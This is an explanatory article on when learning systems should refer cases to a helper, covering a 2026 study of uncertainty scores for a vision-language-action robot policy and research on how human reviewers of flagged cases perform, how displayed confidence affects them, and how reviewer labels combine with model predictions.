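A robot can do harm before anyone corrects it, so it should ask for help early. In 2019, Kunal Menda and colleagues handed control from a learning robot to an expert when the members of an ensemble disagreed. Newer robots use *vision-language-action policies*, which take camera images, a written instruction and the arm's position, and output movements. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) tested referral for one of these policies on ten simulated household tasks, with a stronger policy in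 place of the human helper.

The tests compared several scores. One measured how much two separately trained policies disagreed. Another needed only one policy and used the variance formula from Gaussian process regression, with the network's internal description of a situation as the input x and its descriptions of the training demonstrations as the measured points. This second score therefore depends on how well the demonstrations cover a situation, not on what the robot should do in it.

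At the start, the robot had seen demonstrations of only three of the ten tasks and succeeded 24% of the time. After ten rounds of further training on randomly chosen demonstrations, it succeeded about half the time. The stronger policy succeeded about 80% of the time throughout. Keller and colleagues rated each way of choosing referrals on a scale from 0 (random choice) to 1 (perfect hindsight). The two-policy ensemble got 0.48, and two versions of the single-policy score got 0.50 and 0.51. Two scores based on the language model's confidence in its own words did slightly worse than random.

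However, counting the demonstrations of each task scored 0.52. The robot failed at the tasks without demonstrations, so a method could score well just by flagging those tasks. Choosing which starting positions to refer *within* a task was much harder. The ensemble scored 0.07 on this, and the best single-policy version scored 0.11. Part of the difficulty is luck, since 44% of the variation in outcomes was between repeated attempts at the same task from the same starting position.

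To stay within two percentage points of the stronger policy's success rate, the robot also had to refer most cases to it. The robot could keep only 21% of cases with the ensemble, 30% with the better single-policy score, and 26% with the faster single-policy score. That faster score took 0.8 minutes to compute for 500 situations, compared with 39 minutes for the ensemble.

To get a clearer test within tasks, Keller and colleagues trained new policies on all ten tasks and then changed the starting situations. In one change, which has the same structure as the tank problem, the robot receives an instruction from another task that mentions objects not in the scene. The instruction and the scene are each familiar, but the combination is new. Detectors that examined each input separately had an AUROC of 0.50, while the ensemble reached 0.97 and the better single-policy score about 1.00. This is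 good evidence that a learned representation can reveal an unfamiliar combination of familiar parts.

The scores for the whole policy missed some simpler problems. When the robot's reported arm position was wrong by 3 cm, the ensemble had an AUROC of only 0.62, while a detector that used only the arm's reported state found every case.

With these changes, referral within tasks scored 0.40 for the ensemble and 0.46 for the better single-policy version. But an unfamiliar situation isn't always one where help is useful:

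| Change to the starting situation | Robot's success | Stronger policy's success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 79% |
| Wrist camera blacked out | 0% | 50% |
| Instruction strongly reworded | 13% | 58% |
| Objects named by synonyms | 27% | 68% |

Image noise did not hurt performance, so referring those cases to the stronger policy gained nothing. Moving the camera hurt both policies about equally. When the target object was partly hidden, the stronger policy did 9 percentage points worse than the robot's own policy.

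The stronger policy had trained on the same kinds of changes, so these results are probably optimistic for helpers that haven't. Every referral happened before the robot moved, so the tests didn't cover taking over partway through a task, such as when the robot is carrying a full cup to the table. They also didn't measure whether repeated requests would tire a human helper, because the helper was simulated.

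### The people who receive the cases

A test that counts every referred case as solved can greatly overstate the benefit of flagging, because the referred cases are often hard for people too. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 cases with 95% accuracy and refers the other 20, which it would have answered with 70% accuracy. A perfect reviewer raises overall accuracy from 90% to 96%. A reviewer who gets 75% of these hard cases right raises it only to 91%, even if the same reviewer gets 95% of ordinary cases right.

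Online content moderation commonly works this way, as Nalisnick and colleagues describe. A model detects obviously prohibited posts, and people judge the ambiguous ones. People may well do better than the model on these posts because they can use cultural context and common sense that it lacks. But a moderator who sees only ambiguous posts will be less accurate than one who sees every post, so a manager who compares the two could wrongly conclude that the first is worse at the job.

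Reviewers may also see the model's answer and its confidence. The user studies that Nalisnick and colleagues review don't show that people do better when this confidence is better calibrated. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that people tended to do better when the displayed confidence was skewed away from the calibrated value. Cao and colleagues found that displaying confidence helped, but calibrating it made no difference. In a study by Bansal and colleagues, improving the model made the team of person and model perform worse.

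One explanation, from Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez, is that the person knows things the model doesn't. Suppose a model gives a diagnosis a probability of 70%, and the diagnosis is right in 70% of such cases. A doctor who knows the patients is confident in the diagnosis for half of them, where it is right 95% of the time, and doubtful for the other half, where it is right 45% of the time. The displayed 70% is calibrated overall but too low for the first half and too high for the second, so relying on it would make the doctor too doubtful about the first half and too confident about the second. To be helpful, the model's confidence would have to be calibrated separately for the cases where the doctor is confident and those where she is doubtful.

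The system can combine the reviewer's answer with its own prediction instead of showing the reviewer a probability. Kerrigan and colleagues do this with Bayes' rule. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 and a reviewer who is right 90% of the time says "cat", the combined probability is 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.03), or about 95%. This calculation assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the model's prediction, given the true answer. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that this assumption fails as the model approaches an ideal predictor, and that the combined probabilities then become increasingly miscalibrated. Their experiments with people's labels for photographs support this result. The problem is likely to be worse for flagged cases, where the same blur or odd angle may mislead both the model and the reviewer.

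Showing the reviewer the model's answer first can create the same kind of dependence. Suppose the reviewer in this example sees the model's answer, "cat", copies it half the time, and otherwise judges the photograph as before. The reviewer would then say "cat" for 95% of cats but also for 55% of dogs, and the combined probability of "cat" after that response would be only 80%. A learner that treats this label as independent evidence would become far too confident in its original answer. Hiding the model's answer until the reviewer has responded is the simplest way to avoid this.
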